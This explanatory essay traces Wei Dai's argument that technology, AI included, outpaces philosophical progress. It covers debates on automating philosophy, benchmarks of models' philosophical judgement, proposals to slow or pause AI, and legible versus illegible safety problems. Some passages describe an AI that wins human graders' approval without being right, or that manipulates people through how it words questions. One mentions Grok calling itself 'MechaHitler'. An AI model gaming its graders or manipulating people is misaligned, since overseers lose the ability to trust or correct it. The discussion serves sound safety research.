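Technology was already advancing faster than philosophy, and Shah pointed out that AI makes matters worse only if the gap grows faster with it than without it. He thought the gap might even shrink, because humans are "just barely" capable of philosophy, so there may be more room for improvement, and because philosophical writing is easy to find online, while new technology often requires slow experiments.

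Dai replied that there is probably at least ten times as much scientific and engineering writing as philosophical writing, and that scientists can also use experiments to find their errors. Developers can therefore push an AI much harder on technical problems before it goes badly wrong. They also have more incentive to do so, because the market pays more for technical ability. Shah agreed that experiments give technology an advantage when AIs learn a subject directly, but he thought AIs might have to learn both technology and philosophy indirectly, through human reasoning, in which case technology would have no special advantage. AI's development since then favours Dai's view. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length, did far better in subjects with clear right answers, such as calculus and chemistry, than in free-form writing.

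*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) sets out the opposite view. Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from each other. On his view, thousands of researchers advance it in small steps, using methods much like those of other sciences. If so, an AI that can automate science should be able to automate philosophy, and many copies could work on it at once. Dai asks why, in that case, people understand the nature of philosophy so much less well than that of science or mathematics. Solomonoff induction gives a rough formal account of science, and logic and set theory give one of mathematics, but philosophy has nothing remotely similar. The post's author leaned towards Williamson in an earlier version, but now thinks, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely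 to be right.

Another point in that earlier version was that automating science pays better than automating philosophy, although this could change if philosophy became a bottleneck for science. If technology advances very fast, even a small difference in pace would soon leave philosophy far behind.

A wide gap between AI and philosophical progress would not necessarily do much harm. A researcher working on AI control told Dai that philosophical mistakes would probably do only modest damage "over the next subjective century", and that Dai overestimated how unevenly AI would speed things up. But if AIs think a hundred times as fast as people, they could get through a subjective century in one calendar year, so the estimate would cover very little time for humans.

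### Knowing how and wanting to

Carlsmith agrees that philosophical mistakes are usually survivable, since people make them constantly and survive. They become existential only if they lead humanity permanently down the wrong path. His main example of a mistake that could do this is one about what counts as manipulation. People care a lot about not being manipulated, but they have only a rough idea of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. An advanced AI will meet cases too complex for anyone to understand, and it cannot always ask people, because the way it words the question may determine their answer.

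Carlsmith thinks that philosophy is how people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that ethics, at least, may have no answer that every intelligent being would accept. He therefore wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, the sort that humans would endorse on reflection. An AI needs both the ability and the disposition to do this. Carlsmith expects the ability to arrive eventually, because an AI that is better than humans at everything is also better at philosophy. He worries more about the disposition, since an AI could know exactly how humans would extend a concept like honesty and still reason in some other way. He suggests training AIs on excellent examples of human philosophy, and using AI to help people evaluate work that is too advanced for them to judge alone.

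Dai replied that the essay underemphasized the difficulties. He asked what happens if AIs overtake humans in most fields while their philosophy is still weak or distorted, and thought it would probably be too late to stop by then. Carlsmith himself notes that people may need philosophical ability early, in the systems they use for safety research. Dai also doubted that human graders could stay reliable against an AI that is superhumanly good at winning their approval. Human philosophers disagree so much that many of them must be wrong, so an AI that imitates them all would reproduce their mistakes, and choosing one tradition to imitate would impose it on everyone else.

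The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), and thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. The essay, a guest post for the research group Forethought, argues that AIs could advance philosophy quickly because it needs no laboratories, while physical experiments would slow other fields. It also argues that superintelligent AIs might acquire some true philosophical beliefs through general intelligence, as humans seem to have done even though evolution never selected for such beliefs.

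One of its proposals is that philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning until the AIs are somewhat better at philosophy than the philosophers are, and those AIs then grade the next generation. This works only if each generation can recognise philosophy better than its own. The writer admits that the process may not lead to the truth, since an ideal Kantian philosopher might reason just as well as an ideal utilitarian. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed the writer for Forethought, doubted that repeated self-evaluation works as well as the plan requires.

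In a second proposal, from Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for instance by relying more or less on intuition. They would see which AI does best on questions with checkable answers, then trust it on philosophy. The weakness is that a way of reasoning that works for physics may not work for morality. The essay also suggests trusting the conclusions on which different AIs agree. Dai responded to a similar idea in 2019 by warning that all the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had thought to test.

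### What can be measured

There is strong evidence that AI is speeding up on tasks with a clear standard of success. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, was ready the next day.

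A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but they do not have to trust whoever wrote the proof. An AI can therefore make thousands of attempts, discard the failures and learn from the proofs that pass.

A computer can also check whether a philosophical argument is valid, but not whether its premises are true, which is usually where philosophers disagree. In Newcomb's problem, one side assumes that a player should choose the act that is the best evidence of a good result, and the other assumes the player should choose the act that causes the best result. Each side can give a valid argument, so a proof checker would accept both. One commenter compared judging a philosophical claim to judging whether a chess move is the best available. An argument succeeds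 only if it has an answer to every counterargument, so checking it may be as hard as finding it.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) tests philosophical ability by ranking models on how well they judge philosophical arguments. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, with GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 ahead of Claude Opus 3. Larger models also tended to beat smaller ones of the same generation. These results count against the idea that philosophical skill stands still while other abilities improve, and against a worry that safety training makes models reluctant to question accepted ideas. But the ranking does not show whether models are improving at philosophy as fast as at mathematics or coding.

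*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee et al., 2026) tests whether language models understand theories about the nature of law and can apply them in legal reasoning. Judges with different theories can reach different judgments from the same statutes and precedents. A test can therefore measure how faithfully a model applies a theory without settling which theory is right, but Dai is mainly worried about settling which theories are right.

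Informal estimates of the models' philosophical ability vary. Bentham's Bulldog places current models above most undergraduates but below doctoral students. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in February 2026, Robert Wiblin and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy. A model can be very useful to a philosopher who catches its mistakes and still be unsafe to trust alone. Progress will also become harder to measure once models surpass their human judges, because a judge who disagrees with a model may be unable to tell which of them is wrong.

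## What has the argument been used to support?

Dai first used the argument to suggest ways of slowing AI research. In the comments on *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*, he proposed that he and other members of the forum could:

- persuade more AI researchers to lend credibility to the case against AI progress
- convince the most promising researchers, especially young ones, to choose other careers
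- hire some of the most promising to work in secret
- take the argument to funding agencies and policymakers
- publicise it so widely that talented people would not go into AI in the first place

A critic told Dai that the Singularity Institute looked like a doomsday cult to outsiders and should first earn respect by publishing good AI work. Dai, who had already refused to co-author papers on his own decision theory, thought that gaining credibility this way would do harm because it would directly advance AI. He preferred to give researchers better arguments.

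The idea of secret research met the most resistance. One commenter thought the institute would look hypocritical if it told everyone else to give up AI and then developed it privately, and that a secretive group would be more likely to miss its own mistakes. Another doubted that a small team could make progress, given the resources IBM had needed for Watson, its quiz-playing system. Dai answered that he didn't expect a few people in a basement to build a superintelligence. He wanted to offer jobs to researchers who accepted the argument but could not bear to give up their life's work. His main aim was to keep their results from the public.

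Dai wrote the list for the reader who asked what a persuaded AI researcher should do. The reader replied that it missed the point, because such a researcher still had no good option except to leave the field or work in secret. The reader thought researchers would change course only if they could act on their new beliefs with the skills they had and without ruining their careers. Dai admitted he had misread the question. AI companies later gave researchers a way to do this by hiring them to work on safety, but in 2025 Dai argued that some of this safety work might do harm too.

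### Can anyone slow AI down?

The day after Dai posted his essay, Muehlhauser used its reasoning in an exchange of letters with Bill Hibbard, an emeritus scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012) agreed that AI could be disastrous if it arrived too early. But on 11 April Hibbard had written that AI would be impossible to slow, because companies wanted to cut their wage bills, investors and armies wanted an advantage, and medical researchers wanted cures. He thought any effort spent on slowing AI would do more good if spent on the problems themselves.

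Hibbard also thought the political problems were harder than the technical ones. He feared that an AI would learn the values of its rich and powerful owners and help them dominate everyone else, and this worried him more than an AI failing to learn human values.

Muehlhauser replied on 13 April that slowing AI would be very difficult but not impossible. He argued that a small number of people did the most promising work, and somebody might convince them that capability research "merely brings forward the date" by which humanity must solve some very hard problems. Scientists had changed their minds about their work before, as when Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. Muehlhauser thought that if a few key people did the same, important insights might come years or decades later, much as the world might have waited decades for general relativity without Einstein.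 He also suggested that governments could treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, but warned that this might start an arms race. On politics, he was unsure which kind of problem was harder.

Rotblat is not an encouraging example, since the Manhattan Project finished the bomb without him. Muehlhauser's plan could work only while the few people who held the key ideas were hard to replace.

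On 16 April Hibbard objected to the deadline itself, arguing that any machine clever enough to threaten humanity would also be clever enough to learn human values, so the solution would arrive together with the danger. Muehlhauser answered that being able to learn human values does not motivate a machine to act on them. He compared getting this right in the first superintelligence to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. Language models have since learned a great deal about human values from text, which supports Hibbard's point about ability but doesn't settle the question of motive.

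The dialogue appeared on LessWrong in July 2012 with a link to Dai's essay. It is one of nine pages that the forum lists as linking to the essay, all from 2012 and 2013. The other eight are comments. Later writers, including Dai himself, therefore made similar arguments without citing the essay.

### Does safety research shorten the time?

In 2013 Dai told Muehlhauser he worried that open research on Friendly AI could hasten an unfriendly AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, was running workshops to interest talented young people in the mathematics of Friendly AI. Dai thought this work might do more harm than good because it had little chance of producing a Friendly AI, partly because nobody can quickly become confident in a set of new philosophical ideas. He wanted MIRI to attract people to strategy instead, since he saw no drawback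 to having more people think about what to do.

Muehlhauser agreed that the problem was extremely hard. He thought a nonprofit had only a slim chance of building a Friendly AI first, but also only a slim chance of speeding up AI much. He asked if Dai wouldn't rather have an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it than one with 40. On this view, safety research is worth doing even if nobody finishes it, because every bit makes the eventual AI somewhat better.

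Dai replied that more effort could make the outcome worse. An AI with no interest in humans might turn the world into paperclips, but a nearly friendly AI might care about minds, have the wrong goal for them, and fill the world with suffering. Dai thought a design that aims at human values is closer to causing that suffering than one that ignores them.

Some invented numbers show how this could outweigh the benefit. Suppose the extra 80 points raise the chance of a good future by five percentage points and the chance of a future full of suffering by one point, both at the expense of extinction. The effort is then worthwhile only if the future full of suffering is less than five times as much worse than extinction as the good future is better than it. Muehlhauser had already accepted that near misses could be worse than indifference. He wanted to know how much attempting a Friendly AI raised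 their likelihood, and thought that attempting it was the best way to find out. When Dai asked what MIRI had learned about strategy so far, Muehlhauser answered "Very little". Dai thought this was a lot to risk for information if the work itself might be harmful.

As in his exchange with Nesov, Dai was more worried about the research community that would form around the problem than about MIRI's own attempt. He asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it later decided that the research was too dangerous. Muehlhauser said he understood the concern and invited Dai to discuss it in person with Yudkowsky a few days later. Dai agreed, but warned that Yudkowsky was much better than him at arguing in real time.

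When Dai later asked MIRI about the same risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, a MIRI researcher replied that he expected almost every default path to end in an unfriendly AI. He therefore thought research that sped up AI would mostly make losses happen sooner and would seldom turn a win into a loss. He said he would rather have ten years and AI systems with solid theoretical foundations than twenty years in which people spent nineteen on makeshift methods and one on patching them. Like Nesov's earlier defence of open research, his argument depends on the alternatives having little chance of success. But he considered worldwide coordination only slightly less promising than MIRI's own approach, so the years lost could matter more than he allowed.

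### Why do so few philosophers work on this?

Dai later stated the argument more broadly. In a discussion of AI's philosophical ability, he said that technology would keep advancing faster than philosophy, leaving people without the wisdom to use it well. He saw AI development as an example, because some enthusiasts want to speed it up, believing that AI will automatically come to share their values. He also feared that people might one day be able to make their present values permanent, and do so to show loyalty to a religion or ideology.

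A reader in that discussion doubted that philosophy needed special attention, arguing that people would notice if AIs were bad at it and would not give them power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at maths. Dai thought that hardly anyone relied on AIs for philosophy while they were obviously bad at it, but worried that many people might start to if AIs seemed to improve more than they really had.

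Dai imagined a saner civilisation in which many philosophers worked with AI researchers, sponsors offered huge prizes for ideas, and the public debated slowing AI until metaphilosophy caught up. In October 2025 he asked Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, why so few philosophers worked on AI alignment. Ord had just published research on how AI improves with more computing power, and Dai thought people without philosophical training could have done that research.

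Ord said he divided his research time about evenly between such work and more philosophical questions. He suspected the philosophy was generally more important, but it was harder to tell whether it was on the right path, and fewer people asked for it. He estimated about fifty philosophers engaged with AI safety or effective altruism. Most others had never heard of these problems and probably wouldn't change their life's work if they had. They also had no credible sign that AI developers wanted their help or would use it. Dai compared this to building a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. He could name only one philosopher working closely with alignment researchers, Amanda Askell at Anthropic, but another philosopher in the discussion knew of at least a few there.

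That philosopher had moved into AI safety full-time but had decided against working on Dai's questions because they were so hard to settle. Derek Parfit, for example, spent decades on his book *On What Matters*, trying to resolve the main disputes about ethics, and convinced very few of his colleagues. The philosopher hoped that AI assistants would eventually help by setting out every position on a question, along with the objections and replies. Dai answered that the number of arguments grows exponentially, that philosophers who have read the same ones still disagree, and that people would be tempted to let the AI decide. Both agreed that the problems were hard, but Dai concluded that people should slow AI down, while the philosopher concluded that they should wait for AI's help.

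Dai's request to philosophers became more modest after this discussion. Dai now wanted them to make the problems easier for AI researchers and decision-makers to understand, rather than try to solve them directly, which is very hard.

### How solving a problem could hasten deployment

The reasoning behind that request is in Dai (2025), *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise it, so that they are unlikely to release an AI while it appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, and does not hold back deployment. Safety research can then shorten the time available even when it succeeds:

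1. Leaders hold back an AI because of a problem they recognise.
2. Researchers solve that problem.
3. The leaders see no further reason to wait, and deploy the AI sooner than they otherwise would have.
4. The problems they never recognised are still unsolved, and people have less time to work on them.

Dai considers making an illegible problem legible to leaders almost as good as solving it, because they will then wait for a solution before deploying the AI. Suppose that leaders know about one problem that needs four years of work and overlook another that needs ten, and that researchers start on both at once. The leaders will deploy the AI after four years, when the second problem still needs six. If extra researchers solve the first problem in two years, the leaders will deploy the AI when the second still needs eight. But if somebody convinces them that the second problem is real, they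 will wait the full ten years. Dai also rates making an illegible problem legible above working on it directly, because companies are unlikely to use a solution to a problem they do not recognise.

Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists neglected problems, including AI's need for philosophical competence, how an economy run by AI might concentrate power, and people's tendency to neglect risks when they are trying to do good. He found it hard to believe that anyone could make all these problems clear in time. Future AI advisers might help leaders understand them, but many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would need philosophical competence, a need that most people overlook.

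The idea came to Dai as he tried to understand why he felt bad that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, even though he had long wanted more philosophers in alignment. One critic thought this case showed a flaw in the argument. Carlsmith was going to work on the document that describes how Anthropic's models should behave. The critic argued that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay an AI because that document was poor, so without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and with worse instructions. Another reader suggested that Carlsmith could explain illegible problems to his new colleagues, and Dai hoped he would.

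Several other commenters doubted that leaders wait for solutions at all. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered a similar objection by limiting the argument to problems that are likely to delay deployment. The narrower argument is easier to defend but applies to much less safety research. His remedy of explaining problems to leaders is also weaker, because it gains little time if they are willing to deploy AI with problems they already understand.

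The alignment researcher John Wentworth agreed with much of the conclusion but distrusted the reasoning, because he was wary of any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will react badly to it. He worried more that work on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and gave the example of training models on human ratings. Dai asked why the same suspicion did not apply to the case against capability research. Wentworth said that capability research directly builds something dangerous. Dai replied that even a dangerous AI does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

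Other replies concerned timing. The critic who discussed Carlsmith's job argued that safety research is often most useful just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate the problems and test solutions. The problems will probably be legible by then, so researchers who avoided legible problems would give up the most productive work. Dai also described Christiano's counterargument that people may have to solve legible problems in today's models to learn how to solve less legible ones later. He would ask Christiano whether there were even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

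A reader traced much of the idea to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher. As the reader understood it, Shlegeris looked for problems that AI companies were ignoring but would probably care about by the time they were ready to deploy very powerful AI, so that researchers could have solutions ready. Many safety researchers expect problems to become obvious as AI grows more capable, but Dai doubts that the philosophical ones will. The disagreement is partly about which problems leaders will notice without help. A visible product failure will probably attract attention, but a mistake about which beings matter morally might never produce one.

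### The argument for a pause

Dai also wants to postpone the deadline by pausing AI now, partly so that people can try to solve metaphilosophy. He thinks early safety researchers should have warned that alignment might not be solvable in time without a long pause. He fears that people now working on AI welfare and the concentration of power will make the same mistake. Once their jobs and reputations depend on having promising solutions, they may find it harder to support a pause.

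*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is about a narrower version of this case, in which the extra time goes to alignment research. Michael Dickens (2025), in *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, lists eight problems that people would still have to solve after alignment, including AI welfare, moral error and the misuse of AI. He considers building human-level AI first and using it to solve them, but expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research. By default, he argues, it would therefore set off an intelligence explosion before anyone had the philosophical answers, so this plan would still require a pause at some point.

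Dickens develops the point in *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* (2026), which argues that a single unsolved problem could make the future catastrophically bad. If people had an independent 80% chance of solving each of the eight problems, they would have a 17% chance of solving them all. Raising the chance for one problem to 90% would increase the overall chance to 19%, but a pause that did the same for all eight would increase it to 43%. The calculation exaggerates the benefit of a pause if the problems are related, since progress on one would help with others. Dickens also admits that a pause might not help much, because most people do not care about questions such as AI welfare.

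One reader told Dickens that if people gave a superintelligence the right values, it would probably solve the other problems itself. Dickens replied that "alignment" can mean building an AI that works out what is right and does it, or one that does what people want. He thought almost everyone was working on the second kind, which would not solve the other problems if its users did not care about them.

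The deadline can also be a reason to hurry. A commenter on Dai's views argued that people should build a Friendly AI as fast as possible while trying to ban unfriendly AI, because even a successful ban only buys time and the final solution must come from technical research. Another replied that this doesn't make building a Friendly AI the best plan. In their view, OpenAI made the same mistake when it went from wanting AI to benefit humanity to wanting to build that AI itself. A third had believed since the early 1990s that a long pause would never happen, and wrote that governments might at most manage a "speed bump" too short to solve anything.

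In 2026 a critic raised a different objection to Dai's use of metaphilosophy, arguing that the task may have no solution if it means solving every philosophical problem or finding perfect answers. The critic said Dai and others could then use their failure to solve it to justify policies with very large downsides, such as pauses, without showing that the problem matters that much. The critic thought people could probably secure 80–90% of the future's value through a mixture of philosophy and politics, for instance by letting groups with different moral views bargain.

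Someone who shared some of Dai's pessimism replied that at least one person should work on metaphilosophy full-time in case the other plans rest on a mistake, and that narrowing the question too early would lead people back to those plans. The critic didn't object to some work of this kind. A pause raises a harder problem, because a government that agreed to wait for metaphilosophy would need to know when to stop waiting, and nobody in the exchange proposed a test for that.
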